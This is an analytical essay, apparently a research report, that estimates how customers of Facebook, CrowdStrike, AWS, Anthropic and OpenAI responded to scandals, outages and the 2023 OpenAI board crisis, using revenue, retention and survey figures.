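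Outside forecasts would have been a poor estimate of Facebook's revenue without the scandal. The research firm eMarketer had expected Facebook's advertising revenue to grow by 30% in the first quarter of 2018, but it grew by 50%, according to eMarketer's *Facebook Users and Advertisers Appear to Be Standing Pat* (2018). An analyst who used that forecast as the baseline would have concluded that the scandal increased revenue.

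### The slowdown announced in July 2018

Facebook's shares lost more than $50 billion in value in the week the scandal broke, according to The Irish Times' *Investors, lawmakers and advertisers put pressure on Facebook*. They recovered within about two months. In Facebook's *Second Quarter 2018 Results Conference Call* (2018), the chief financial officer, Dave Wehner, told investors that revenue growth would drop by a "high single digit" number of percentage points in each of the next two quarters, and the shares lost about $120 billion the next day. Growth fell by nine points in the third quarter, as forecast, but by only three in the fourth.

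Wehner gave three reasons: exchange rates, a shift toward products that earned less from advertising, and new privacy choices for users. He did not mention lost trust, but he had a motive not to, so each explanation needs checking against the figures.

Exchange rates explain some of the slowdown in Facebook's revenue growth. A weak dollar had raised the dollar value of foreign sales in late 2017 and early 2018. At constant exchange rates, growth was 44% in the last quarter of 2017, then 42%, 38% and 34% in the first three quarters of 2018. That is a drop of 10 percentage points, compared with 14 without the currency adjustment. Growth was already slowing before the scandal could have had much effect.

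The product changes also began before March 2018. In January, Facebook announced that it was showing people fewer viral videos and that its changes had cut time spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. It was also promoting Stories, which are photos and videos that disappear after a day, and ads there were not yet as profitable as ads in the main feed.

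Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018, is the best explanation for the dip in European users. The law required Facebook to ask users to review how it used their data, and Zuckerberg said that monthly users in Europe fell by about a million as a result. The timing supports his explanation, since European daily users rose by 5 million in the quarter that included the scandal's first two weeks and fell in the quarter when the law took effect. User numbers stayed flat in the US and Canada, where the law did not apply. Wehner said GDPR had also slowed European advertising revenue, though less than exchange rates had.

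Facebook's user numbers in North America were flat because the market was mature. About half the population of the US and Canada already used Facebook every day, and growth there had stopped before the scandal. The scandal might still have caused a small loss that doesn't show in the totals, if Facebook would otherwise have added about a million users a quarter.

Ad prices are the best evidence on whether advertisers were leaving, because the average price should have fallen if many bidders had left the auctions. In the second quarter of 2018, the average price rose by 17%, while the number of ads Facebook showed rose by 21%. Currency changes contributed perhaps four points of the price increase, but advertisers were still paying more per ad.

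The scandal may still have slowed revenue without driving anyone away. Facebook introduced some new privacy choices because of GDPR and others because of public anger over the scandal. Both made ads harder to target, and outsiders cannot separate their effects on revenue.

A crude interrupted time series gives an idea of how large the combined effect could be. Constant-currency revenue growth fell by two points between the last quarter of 2017 and the first of 2018. At that rate of decline, it would have reached 38% in the third quarter, but it was 34%. The four-point difference is worth about $410 million, or 3% of that quarter's revenue. Two quarters are far too few to establish a trend, and even this estimate includes the effects of GDPR and Stories as well as the scandal.

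### Why the usage figures disagree

Two widely quoted figures for Facebook use after the scandal measure different things, though they seem to contradict each other. The measurement company comScore reported a 7% rise, and the analytics firm Mixpanel reported a fall of nearly 20%.

ComScore counted 188.6 million people in the US using Facebook on a mobile device in April 2018, 7% more than in April 2017, according to TechRadar's *What scandal?*, which took the number from a Goldman Sachs note. Electronics360's *Facebook's Post-scandal Backlash May Be Nonexistent* (2018) reported from the same data that the average visitor spent close to 40 minutes a day on Facebook, up nearly 20% in a year and about 4% from March. These figures leave out computers, so they would rise if people merely moved from laptops to phones.

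*Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests* (Hern, 2019) reported Mixpanel data showing that actions such as likes, shares and posts had dropped by almost 20% since April 2018. The total fell by more than 10% within a month, recovered somewhat over the summer, and fell again in the autumn and winter, apart from a brief rally around the US midterm elections.

The comScore and Mixpanel figures can both be true, since more people may visit while each posts less. Neither isolates the effect of the scandal. Most of comScore's one-year comparison covers months before the news broke. Mixpanel's baseline is April, the first full month afterwards, so its series has no pre-scandal level for comparison. Arguments about the scandal may also have made that month unusually busy.

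People were also spending less time on Facebook before the scandal. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, found that time on the main site was down 5% in January 2018, or 8% per person (Fortune, 2018). Time per user on Instagram rose by 7%. Facebook owns Instagram and sells the ads on it, so the company could still make money from a user who switched from the main site to Instagram. Its total revenue therefore can't show how many people cut back on or left the main site.

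Users' trust in Facebook fell more than their use of it. Three months after the story broke, eMarketer's *Changes to Facebook Advertising After Cambridge Analytica* reported that users were more worried about privacy and thought less of the platform, but few seemed to have deleted their profiles. Deleting an account means losing touch with people who stay. Nadja, a Berlin account manager who disliked the data breach, told DW that everyone would have to leave and join something else.

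eMarketer did lower its forecast for the time US adults would spend on Facebook, so it expected some effect. It thought that the weak North American user numbers in the first quarter were unlikely to have much to do with privacy.

### The advertisers that paused

Firefox maker Mozilla, the large German bank Commerzbank and speaker maker Sonos were among the best-known companies to stop advertising on Facebook in March 2018. Sonos planned to stay away for only a week. Commerzbank was back by 25 April, less than five weeks after it left. Its marketing head, Uwe Hellmann, told DW that Facebook had specifically assured the bank that it would prevent a repeat.

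Mozilla stopped advertising on Facebook for about three years. As of June 2020, it had not advertised on Facebook or Instagram since March 2018, according to its *We're proud to join #StopHateForProfit* (2020). The first later campaign listed in Mozilla's *Our approach to advertising on Facebook platforms* dates from May 2021. By then Mozilla had a new marketing executive, who reasoned that many of the people who most needed its privacy tools spent their time on Facebook. To reconcile the ads with its principles, Mozilla published whom it was targeting and why.

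Mozilla was not a typical advertiser, because privacy is part of what it sells and leaving Facebook publicly was good marketing. Jascha Kaykas-Wolff, its marketing chief in 2018, said in eMarketer's *Mozilla Still Isn't Ready to Advertise on Facebook Again* that the company had already finished its own evaluation of Facebook while the public argument was going on. The scandal may have affected the timing of the decision more than the decision itself.

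### The boycott of July 2020

Two years later advertisers left in much larger numbers, for a different reason. On 17 June 2020 six organizations, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, a civil rights group, asked large companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, accused Facebook of failing to act against hate speech (Common Sense Media, *ADL, NAACP, Sleeping Giants, Common Sense, Free Press, and Color of Change*, 2020).

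More than 400 large advertisers, including Verizon, Patagonia and The North Face, joined a boycott of advertising on Facebook, according to the German trade magazine W&V's *Unilever beendet Werbeboykott auf Facebook*. Unilever stayed away for six months and returned in January 2021, saying it was encouraged by Facebook's commitments and progress. The number of participants overstates the lost business because some had little advertising to withdraw. Mozilla, for example, had bought no Facebook ads for two years when it joined.

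Revenue is hard to interpret because the boycott fell in the middle of the pandemic. Facebook (2020) reported that advertising revenue grew by 10% in the second quarter and at about the same rate in the first three weeks of July. These similar rates don't rule out an effect, because growth was recovering during the second quarter. Facebook's first-quarter release reported flat advertising revenue in the first three weeks of April, so growth over the rest of the second quarter must have averaged about 13%, higher than in July.

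July's 10% was therefore a slowdown of about three points. If the boycott caused the whole slowdown, Facebook lost roughly $180 million that month, about 0.2% of its revenue for the year. The loss could be larger, because growth in June was probably above the 13% average. If June's growth had already reached 20%, the loss would be almost $600 million by the same calculation, still less than 1% of the year's revenue.

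Third-quarter revenue was $21.47 billion, up 22%. If all of July grew at 10%, August and September must have averaged about 28%. The jump probably came from the move to online shopping during the pandemic, which brought in advertisers who needed Facebook more than Unilever did. The end of a boycott by a few hundred firms can't explain a jump of that size, especially as Unilever was still absent. Growth reached 33% in the fourth quarter.

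### What regulators did

Regulators punished Facebook more visibly than its customers did. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook would pay a $5 billion penalty and accept new restrictions and changes to its corporate structure. The FTC (2019) had charged the company with breaking a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook had set aside $3 billion for the settlement, which cut its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) by 20 percentage points. The UK's data regulator fined it £500,000.

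The FTC did not stop anyone from buying ads, so Facebook's revenue reflects customers' choices better than Boeing's deliveries do. The FTC's penalty equaled about 27 days of Facebook's revenue at its mid-2019 rate.

Facebook also spent heavily to repair the damage. Its costs rose by 53% in the year to the third quarter of 2018 while revenue rose by 33%, and its operating margin fell from 50% to 42%. Wehner had listed safety and security among the main reasons for the extra spending, along with new products, marketing and content, and expected margins to settle in the mid-30s over several years. Pressure from lawmakers and the public could raise Facebook's costs without customers leaving. On 24 July 2019, the day the FTC announced its penalty, Facebook reported that quarterly revenue had risen by 28%.

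## Do cloud and software outages drive business customers away?

An outage costs business customers money in lost sales and working time, and they can usually tell which supplier was responsible. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, by contrast, cost Facebook's advertisers nothing. Outages should therefore be more likely than other kinds of failure to drive customers away.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

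CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and later sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike had also failed to control the release, sending the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

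CrowdStrike's results make its outage the best documented for studying customers' choices. The company reports annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscription contracts. Net new recurring revenue is the change in that total over a quarter, or new sales minus cancellations and reductions.

| Quarter to the end of | Recurring revenue ($ billion) | Net new ($ million) | Net new, change on a year earlier | Gross retention | Net retention |
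| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | 3.44 | 282 | +27% | – | 119% |
| April 2024 | 3.65 | 212 | +22% | – | – |
| July 2024 | 3.86 | 218 | +11% | – | – |
| October 2024 | 4.02 | 153 | −31% | over 97% | 115% |
| January 2025 | 4.24 | 224 | −21% | 97% | 112% |
| April 2025 | 4.44 | 194 | −8% | 97% | – |
| July 2025 | 4.66 | 221 | +2% | – | – |
| October 2025 | 4.92 | 265 | +73% | – | – |
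| January 2026 | 5.25 | 331 | +48% | – | 115% |
| April 2026 | 5.51 | 256 | +32% | – | – |
| July 2026 | 5.84 | 333 | +51% | higher | higher |
| October 2026 | 6.26 | 419 | +58% | – | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. Most of the numbers are CrowdStrike's own. The April 2024 row comes from Quartr's *CrowdStrike (CRWD) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2026), and the October 2026 row comes from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). The January 2026 quarter's additions are the year's total in CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K* (2026) minus the additions in the three earlier quarters.

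CrowdStrike added $153 million in new business in the first full quarter after the outage, 31% less than a year earlier (CrowdStrike, 2024). The gap narrowed over the next two quarters, and by July 2025 the company was adding slightly more than in the same quarter of 2024.

Revenue was a much slower indicator. It grew by 29% in that same first quarter, because CrowdStrike spreads the revenue from each subscription over its term, generally one to three years. Growth had slowed to 20% by the quarter to April 2025, when new business was already recovering. Share prices were also misleading. CrowdStrike's shares returned 36% in the year to January 2025, compared with 28% for technology companies in the S&P 500, even though its net new recurring revenue had dropped by a quarter in the second half of that year.

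### Customers stayed but bought less

Hardly any CrowdStrike customers left after its July 2024 outage. In November 2024, chief executive George Kurtz told investors that gross retention was over 97%, down by less than half a percentage point (AllMind, *CRWD Q3 2025 Earnings Call*). CrowdStrike (2025) reported 97% again for the following quarter. Net retention fell much further, from 119% in January 2024 to 112% a year later. Because gross retention barely moved, nearly all of that fall came from customers who stayed but expanded their subscriptions less than usual.

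CrowdStrike's gross retention rate can understate lost business. When the company went public in 2019, it counted only customers who had left altogether as losses, so a customer that halved its spending still counted as fully retained. If CrowdStrike still calculates the rate that way, spending cuts by remaining customers appear only in net retention.

Long contracts also delayed any departures. A substantial majority of CrowdStrike's customers sign for more than a year, and the company counts a contract as recurring revenue even after it expires, as long as negotiations continue. If the average contract lasts two years, only half come up for renewal in a year, so a 97% retention rate would mean that CrowdStrike kept about 94% of the revenue customers could have withdrawn. The company warned in its *Form 10-K* that cancellations might come later.

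Customers don't seem to have left CrowdStrike in large numbers when their contracts came up for renewal after the July 2024 outage. By July 2026, most must have faced at least one renewal, and CrowdStrike (2026) reported that its gross and net retention rates had both risen. It gave no figures, but many delayed departures would have pushed both rates down.

Net retention also shows how much of each year's growth came from existing customers and how much from new ones. Growth from existing customers is the net retention rate minus 100%, multiplied by recurring revenue at the start of the year. New customers account for the rest.

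| Year to January | Added in total ($ million) | From existing customers | From new customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 875 | 485 | 390 |
| 2025 | 805 | 410 | 395 |
| 2026 | 1,010 | 635 | 375 |

The retention rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the split between existing and new customers could be off by about $20 million either way. Even so, the whole decline in the year of the outage came from existing customers, and new customers brought in about as much as before. Switching costs should produce the opposite pattern, because only existing customers face them.

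One reason may be that half of that year came before the outage, so strong sales to new customers in the first half could have made up for weak sales in the second. Annual rates cannot separate the two halves. The other likely reason is that CrowdStrike compensated its existing customers in a way that reduced its recurring revenue from them.

### How free products reduce recurring revenue

After the outage, CrowdStrike offered customers "commitment packages", which could include discounts, extra Falcon modules (add-on products for particular security tasks), flexible payment terms or longer subscriptions at no extra charge. CrowdStrike expected the packages to reduce its subscription revenue by about $30 million in each of the two quarters after July 2024.

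A free extension reduces recurring revenue even if the customer pays what it had agreed to pay. Suppose a company has a one-year subscription for $1.2 million and CrowdStrike gives it three extra months. The contract is now worth $1.2 million over 15 months, or $960,000 a year, so recurring revenue from that customer falls by 20%. Free modules have a similar effect. If a customer would have bought a module for $200,000 but gets it free, CrowdStrike loses that sale.

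Some of this business was only postponed, because customers that came to depend on a free module might pay for it at renewal. CrowdStrike delivered many of the packages through Falcon Flex, a contract in which the customer commits to a total budget and can turn on modules as needed. In November 2024 Kurtz predicted that Flex would speed up growth in the second half of the following year, which is roughly what happened.

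The packages also gave customers a reason to buy more. Kurtz said that a large travel company disrupted by the outage asked for the package's prices, went from eight modules to 14 in one deal, and raised its spending by more than $15 million. Kurtz had every reason to pick a flattering example, but a customer known to be angry is in a good position to bargain, and airlines may have won similar discounts on the 737 MAX.

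CrowdStrike (2025) also recorded $39.7 million of outage-related expenses in the quarter to April 2025 alone, mostly classed as general and administrative. In the quarter to July 2026, this item, which includes insurance payments, was a net gain of $14.5 million.

### How much business did CrowdStrike lose?

An estimate depends on an assumption about how much CrowdStrike would have added without the outage. Its additions are seasonal and peak in the quarter to January, so the safest baseline is the same quarter a year earlier. The table applies three growth rates to that baseline for the four quarters from August 2024 to July 2025, in which CrowdStrike actually added $792 million.

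| Assumed yearly growth in additions | Expected additions ($ million) | Shortfall ($ million) | First quarter back on the assumed path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 934 | 142 | July 2025 |
| 6%, the rate in the year to January 2024 | 990 | 198 | October 2025 |
| 16%, the rate from February to July 2024 | 1,084 | 292 | July 2026 |

The middle row is the most plausible. The first row is too low because additions had been growing, and the third extrapolates too far from six good months. A shortfall of about $200 million is a fifth of the new business CrowdStrike could have expected that year and about 4% of its recurring revenue in July 2025. That is a small loss for an outage that disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

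All three rows assume that the outage caused the whole difference. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because CrowdStrike's recurring revenue growth had already slowed from 48% in the year to January 2023 to 34% in the next. The estimate also mixes lost sales with giveaways. MarketBeat (2024) reported that CrowdStrike expected a hit of about $30 million to its additions in the quarter to January 2025, and the actual drop from a year earlier was $58 million.

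Few of the customers that held back from CrowdStrike seem to have bought from SentinelOne, a smaller company that sells similar software. SentinelOne added about $54 million of recurring revenue in the quarter to October 2024, compared with $52 million a year earlier, while CrowdStrike's additions fell by $70 million over the same period. Some customers may have turned to Microsoft, which publishes no comparable figure. Most of CrowdStrike's shortfall appears to come from customers postponing purchases or getting discounts.

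The later growth rates exaggerate the recovery. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that additions in the quarter to October 2025 had grown by 73%, but the comparison was with the worst quarter after the outage. Compared with the quarter to October 2023, additions had grown by 19% over two years, or about 9% a year. The 2026 figures have less of this problem. CrowdStrike added a record $333 million in the quarter to July 2026, then $419 million in the next quarter.

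CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy the security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. If the deal closes, the combined company's figures will be hard to compare with the ones above.

### The AWS outages of 2021 and 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 20 October 2025 a fault in its northern Virginia data centers disrupted thousands of businesses for most of a day. Two automated processes that maintain internet address records interfered with each other and left the address of DynamoDB, a widely used database service, blank. Other AWS services that rely on DynamoDB then failed too. The businesses affected included Snapchat, Lloyds Bank in Britain and the payment app Venmo.

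AWS does not publish retention rates, so the evidence has to come from its sales and market share. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimated that businesses spent $107 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025 and $119 billion in the fourth, up 28% and 30% from a year earlier. Amazon's share slipped from 29% to 28% between the two quarters.

The outage may have contributed to that one-point loss, but AWS's share had already been falling by about a third of a point per quarter since 2022, when it was about 33%. Synergy publishes whole percentages, so a reported drop of one point could be anything from almost zero to almost two. Each point is worth $1.2 billion a quarter, so AWS could have lost several hundred million dollars of business in the fourth quarter without it showing in these figures.

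AWS's sales growth sped up after the outage, from 20% in the third quarter to 24% in the fourth, its fastest in more than three years. But customers had just over two months to react before the year ended, and moving a large application to another provider can take longer than that.

In an earlier outage, on 7 December 2021, an automated process overloaded AWS's internal network in the same Virginia region and disrupted services for several hours. AWS's annual sales growth fell from 40% at the time to 20% a year later. Growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, also slowed, from 46% to 31%, as companies everywhere cut their cloud bills. Amazon's market share stayed at about a third throughout 2022. This suggests that the outage had little or no lasting effect on AWS's position in the market.

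Customers could also have responded by dividing their work among several providers, but surveys show no sign of such a shift after 2021. Flexera, which sells software for managing cloud spending, asks companies every year whether they have a strategy of using more than one cloud. In 2021, 92% said yes, compared with 87% in 2023. The share was already so high that it could hardly rise, so the survey is a poor test of whether customers made this shift, much like McKinsey's measure of AI use.

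Most firms that use several clouds keep different applications on each one. A retailer might run its website on AWS and its data analysis on Google's cloud, so an AWS failure would still take down the website. A firm is protected only if it can run the same application on both clouds, which means paying for duplicate systems and for engineers who know both.

A cheaper precaution is to keep a second copy in another AWS region, since both outages began in Virginia. Customers that do this spend more with AWS, so an outage can increase the sales of the company that caused it, at least among customers that take reliability seriously but do not want to switch providers.

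There is some evidence that customers want to use several providers together. At the end of November 2025, about six weeks after the outage, Amazon and Google launched a service that connects their clouds by private links. They must have begun work on it before October, so customers probably wanted it already, though the outage may have helped sell it.

### The Claude outages of spring 2026

Anthropic's Claude models had repeated outages in the spring of 2026, including a widespread one on 2 March, but business adoption still rose. Ramp's overall adoption rate made its exceptional jump that month, and by April more of Ramp's firms were paying Anthropic than OpenAI, according to the figures Ramp published at the time.

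This is in one respect a stronger test than the CrowdStrike case, because many small firms pay for Claude by the month and could have cancelled in April. If many had cancelled and new customers hadn't replaced them, Ramp's index would have fallen.

Rising demand can itself cause outages, which makes it hard to measure how outages affect adoption. Anthropic attributed its problems in March to unprecedented demand. An AI company has a limited number of chips, and its service is most likely to fail when new customers arrive faster than it can add chips. Outages and adoption would then rise together even if every outage drove some customers away, and a simple comparison would make outages appear to attract customers.

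Anthropic was also growing so fast that it could have lost considerable business without outsiders noticing. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April 2026. If the outages cost it a tenth of the new business it would otherwise have won, revenue would have reached about $32 billion without them, and no outsider could have detected the $2 billion difference.

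Adoption counts would also miss most of the harm among firms that pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, because these firms can send requests to OpenAI while Claude is down and still count as Anthropic customers. If an outage persuaded an Anthropic customer to open an OpenAI account as well, the counts would show a gain for OpenAI and no loss for Anthropic.

Comparing customers who were more and less exposed to an outage would give a better estimate, as a similar comparison did for Southwest's fares during the 737 MAX grounding. An outage during the European morning interrupts work in Berlin while most of San Francisco is asleep. If customers in Berlin then cut their spending relative to customers in San Francisco, the outage would be the likely cause, because the same data centers serve customers worldwide and the hour of a failure has little to do with either city's interest in AI. Anthropic has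 the data for this comparison, but outsiders do not.

### How demand for AI hides the losses

The same problem affects the figures for CrowdStrike and AWS, because both companies sell more when their customers adopt AI. Kurtz attributed CrowdStrike's strong results in 2026 to "the Mythos moment", a reference to Claude Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability. He argued that Mythos had convinced ordinary businesses that they needed security to use AI.

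CrowdStrike's forecast revisions roughly measure how much demand exceeded the company's expectations. In June 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) raised its forecast for growth in annual additions by 5.2 points to 27.7%, which implies an earlier forecast of 22.5%. It raised the forecast to 34% in August, and secwatch.observer reported a further increase to 45% in November. CrowdStrike added $1.01 billion in the previous year, so the revisions from June to November are worth about $225 million, slightly more than the best estimate of what the outage cost the company. By late 2026, the outage would be hard to detect from recurring revenue alone.

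It is harder to say how much of the extra demand came from AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributed the October quarter's growth to customers replacing other products with Falcon through Flex contracts. Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's product for securing AI agents, passed $100 million of recurring revenue in its first year. CrowdStrike added $1.34 billion in total over the four quarters to October, so Guardian can account for less than a tenth of that growth. Fear of AI-assisted attacks may also have led customers to buy CrowdStrike's ordinary security products, but the company does not report why customers buy.

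A few AI companies can spend enough on cloud computing to offset the loss of many ordinary customers. Two weeks after AWS's October 2025 outage, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years, an average of $5.4 billion a year. AWS's sales were running at about $142 billion a year in the fourth quarter. Once OpenAI is using the full amount, its payments could replace customers worth almost 4% of AWS's sales, so total sales would not show that they had left.

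Market totals are also limited evidence of whether the outage put businesses off cloud services in general. Cloud spending grew faster after the outage, which seems to rule out a general retreat, but the total includes AI companies that rent enormous numbers of chips and have few alternatives. If a bank delayed its move to the cloud by a year because of the outage, the delay would not be visible in a market that grew by $12 billion in a single quarter.

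## What did OpenAI's business customers do after the November 2023 board crisis?

Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, OpenAI's suffered no damage in its board crisis of November 2023, because the products kept working throughout.

On Friday 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's commercial arm but could not stop the dismissal, because a nonprofit controlled the company. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, then replaced her on Monday with Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch (Digiday, *OpenAI's upheaval raises new questions about the industry's generative AI players*). The same day, Microsoft hired Altman to lead a new research team, and about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought him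 back. On Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced that he would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*).

Customers had more reason to fear a mass resignation than the loss of one executive. Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives, that an executive's departure often has little short-term effect on customers. Losing most of the staff could disrupt product plans, customer support and the service itself.

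Businesses that bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud had some protection that OpenAI's direct customers did not. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had the rights, data and computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

### What customers said that week

The Information reported on the Monday, citing a person familiar with the situation, that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Others approached Google Cloud and Cohere, a smaller AI company, and many were considering a move to Azure. The Information warned of a possible exodus that could devastate OpenAI.

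Rivals encouraged inquiries from OpenAI's customers. Amazon Web Services set up a team to answer their questions (Wahba, 2023, *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny*). A week later its chief executive, Adam Selipsky, said the episode proved that "there will not be one model to rule them all" (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Shakeup Has Companies Seeking Alternatives*, Cohere's president, Martin Kon, reported a significant increase in inquiries, and Arjun Bansal, whose company Log10 sells tools for building on AI models, had more calls from customers who wanted to rely less on OpenAI.

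These reports are weak evidence that customers were leaving. An inquiry takes little effort, and most of the people describing the rush stood to gain from it. A customer that moved to Azure would have changed suppliers but kept using OpenAI's models. Some moves had nothing to do with the crisis. Morgan Stanley, one of OpenAI's best-known customers, had planned its shift to Microsoft's services well before Altman's dismissal.

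Enterprise Technology Research (ETR), which surveys corporate technology buyers, quickly asked OpenAI and Microsoft customers how they were reacting. SiliconANGLE's *The OpenAI meltdown* (2023) printed six replies from technology managers at large financial firms, insurers and a nonprofit, but gave no sample size, question wording or percentages. One manager wrote that "OpenAI is dead from my point of view", another was inclined to avoid both companies until things settled, and a third said the news meant hedging among several suppliers. SiliconANGLE concluded that many customers were pausing, but it called the comments anecdotal, and six are too few to show how many customers paused.

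Startup Snapshot, which collects data on young technology companies, surveyed 166 people in its network between 20 and 23 November for *How Open is OpenAI?* (2023). Founders made up 42% of the respondents.

| Question | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| How has your view of the risk of using OpenAI's products changed? | Grew dramatically 11%, grew slightly 43%, same 43%, fell slightly 3% |
| Has the situation made you uncertain about using OpenAI's technology in your company? (founders only) | Yes 23%, somewhat 12%, not sure 12%, not at all 53% |
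| What will the effect be? (selected answers) | Slower success for OpenAI 52%, an opening for new AI companies 24%, slower AI development 9%, distrust of AI 3% |

Most respondents who saw more risk saw only slightly more, and more than half of the founders felt no uncertainty. Respondents also expected the crisis to affect OpenAI but have almost no effect on business adoption of AI overall. Only about 70 founders answered, and 35% of them felt at least some uncertainty. Even if they had been a random sample, which they were not, the true share could easily be 25% or 45%. The survey had no question about whether they would stop paying OpenAI.

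### What they bought

On 29 November, twelve days after his dismissal, Altman told staff in a message OpenAI also published that the company "did not lose a single customer". This may well be true of large companies with contracts, though it can hardly be true of everyone who paid by the month. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, had gone on sale only that August, so any customer with a one-year contract had at least nine months left.

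Revenue is a better test, although the public figures for OpenAI come from press reports and include consumers who pay for ChatGPT.

| Reported for | Annualized revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Late August 2023 | about $0.96 billion |
| Mid-October 2023 | $1.3 billion |
| Late December 2023 | $1.6 billion |
| June 2024 | $3.4 billion |

The August figure is 12 times the $80 million a month that Fortune (2023) reported. The next two figures come from a story in The Information, under a headline about customers shrugging off the drama. The story ran on 30 December, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly tops $1.6B* (2024).

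The December figure is much weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The Information calculated it from the previous month's revenue, which was probably November's. The crisis began more than halfway through that month, so most of that revenue came in before Altman's dismissal or under contracts signed earlier.

In June 2024, Altman told staff that OpenAI's annualized revenue had more than doubled in about six months (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*). That is growth of about 13% a month, compared with about 11% a month between mid-October and the December report. In dollars, OpenAI added about $300 million of annualized revenue a month after the crisis, up from about $150 million a month during the autumn. Growth might have been even faster without the crisis, but a customer exodus on the scale The Information had described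 would be difficult to reconcile with this acceleration.

The number of business users also rose quickly. ChatGPT Enterprise had about 150,000 users in January 2024 and more than 600,000 in early April, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI told CIO Dive that it had more than 1 million paying business users by September, and by December 2025 it counted more than 7 million workplace seats. These three categories may not cover the same products, and there is no figure from before the crisis to compare them with. The September 2024 figure is the most useful because the earliest one-year Enterprise contracts had just come up for renewal. The total was still rising then, but by about 80,000 users a month, down from about 150,000 a month in early 2024.

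The crisis did not deter investors either. SiliconANGLE had guessed in November that it might have cut OpenAI's $90 billion valuation by half or more. By the end of December OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money at a valuation of at least $100 billion, and in October 2024 it did so at $157 billion.

### Did firms put off buying AI altogether?

The share of business customers of Ramp, the corporate card company, that paid for any AI rose steadily from the start of 2023 until a June when it fell for the first time, from 42.5% to 42%, The Information reported. That June must have been in 2025, because Ramp put the share at 35% in March 2025 and nearly 47% in January 2026. The first fall came 19 months after the board crisis, and Ramp later revised the fall to be smaller.

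Ramp's Kharazian linked that decline to companies that had cancelled chatbot subscriptions. The Information suggested these companies were turning to free alternatives such as Gemini.

An unbroken rise rules out a drop in AI adoption in November or December 2023. It also makes a large loss of customers at OpenAI unlikely, because OpenAI had so much of the market that such a loss would have pulled down the overall share. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had less than 1% of Ramp's firms in mid-2023. But growth could have slowed without turning negative. Under 7% of Ramp's firms paid for AI in 2023, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead*, so even a month without growth would have left the share only a point or so lower than otherwise.

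Other measures of business AI use also rose through the crisis. In the Census Bureau's survey, which then asked a narrower question than it does now, the share of US firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, found in Ramp's spending report for early 2024 that card transactions for AI software had risen 293% in a year, compared with 6% for all software.

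In the same report, Tunguz found that the customer growth rate at the most popular AI vendors was 78% lower in early 2024 than a year before. Most of these vendors had hardly any customers at the start of 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, and growth rates that begin so high nearly always fall, though the timing would also fit an effect of the crisis on AI vendors as a whole. The slowdown included vendors that had no connection with OpenAI's board.

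### Did the crisis begin OpenAI's loss of share?

OpenAI's share of the business market fell substantially after 2023. The usual source for this is the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which estimates how companies divide their use of AI models. Its estimates cover use through an application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which gained the most share.

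| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | 31% |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | 23% |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 12% |

The 2024 row comes from a survey of 600 technology buyers, reported in NBC Miami's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion*. The mid-2025 row comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), which surveyed 150 technical managers. The late-2025 row comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed about 500 US decision-makers. Menlo measured workloads in mid-2025 and approximate spending in late 2025, so OpenAI's apparent recovery from 25% to 27% may only reflect the change of method.

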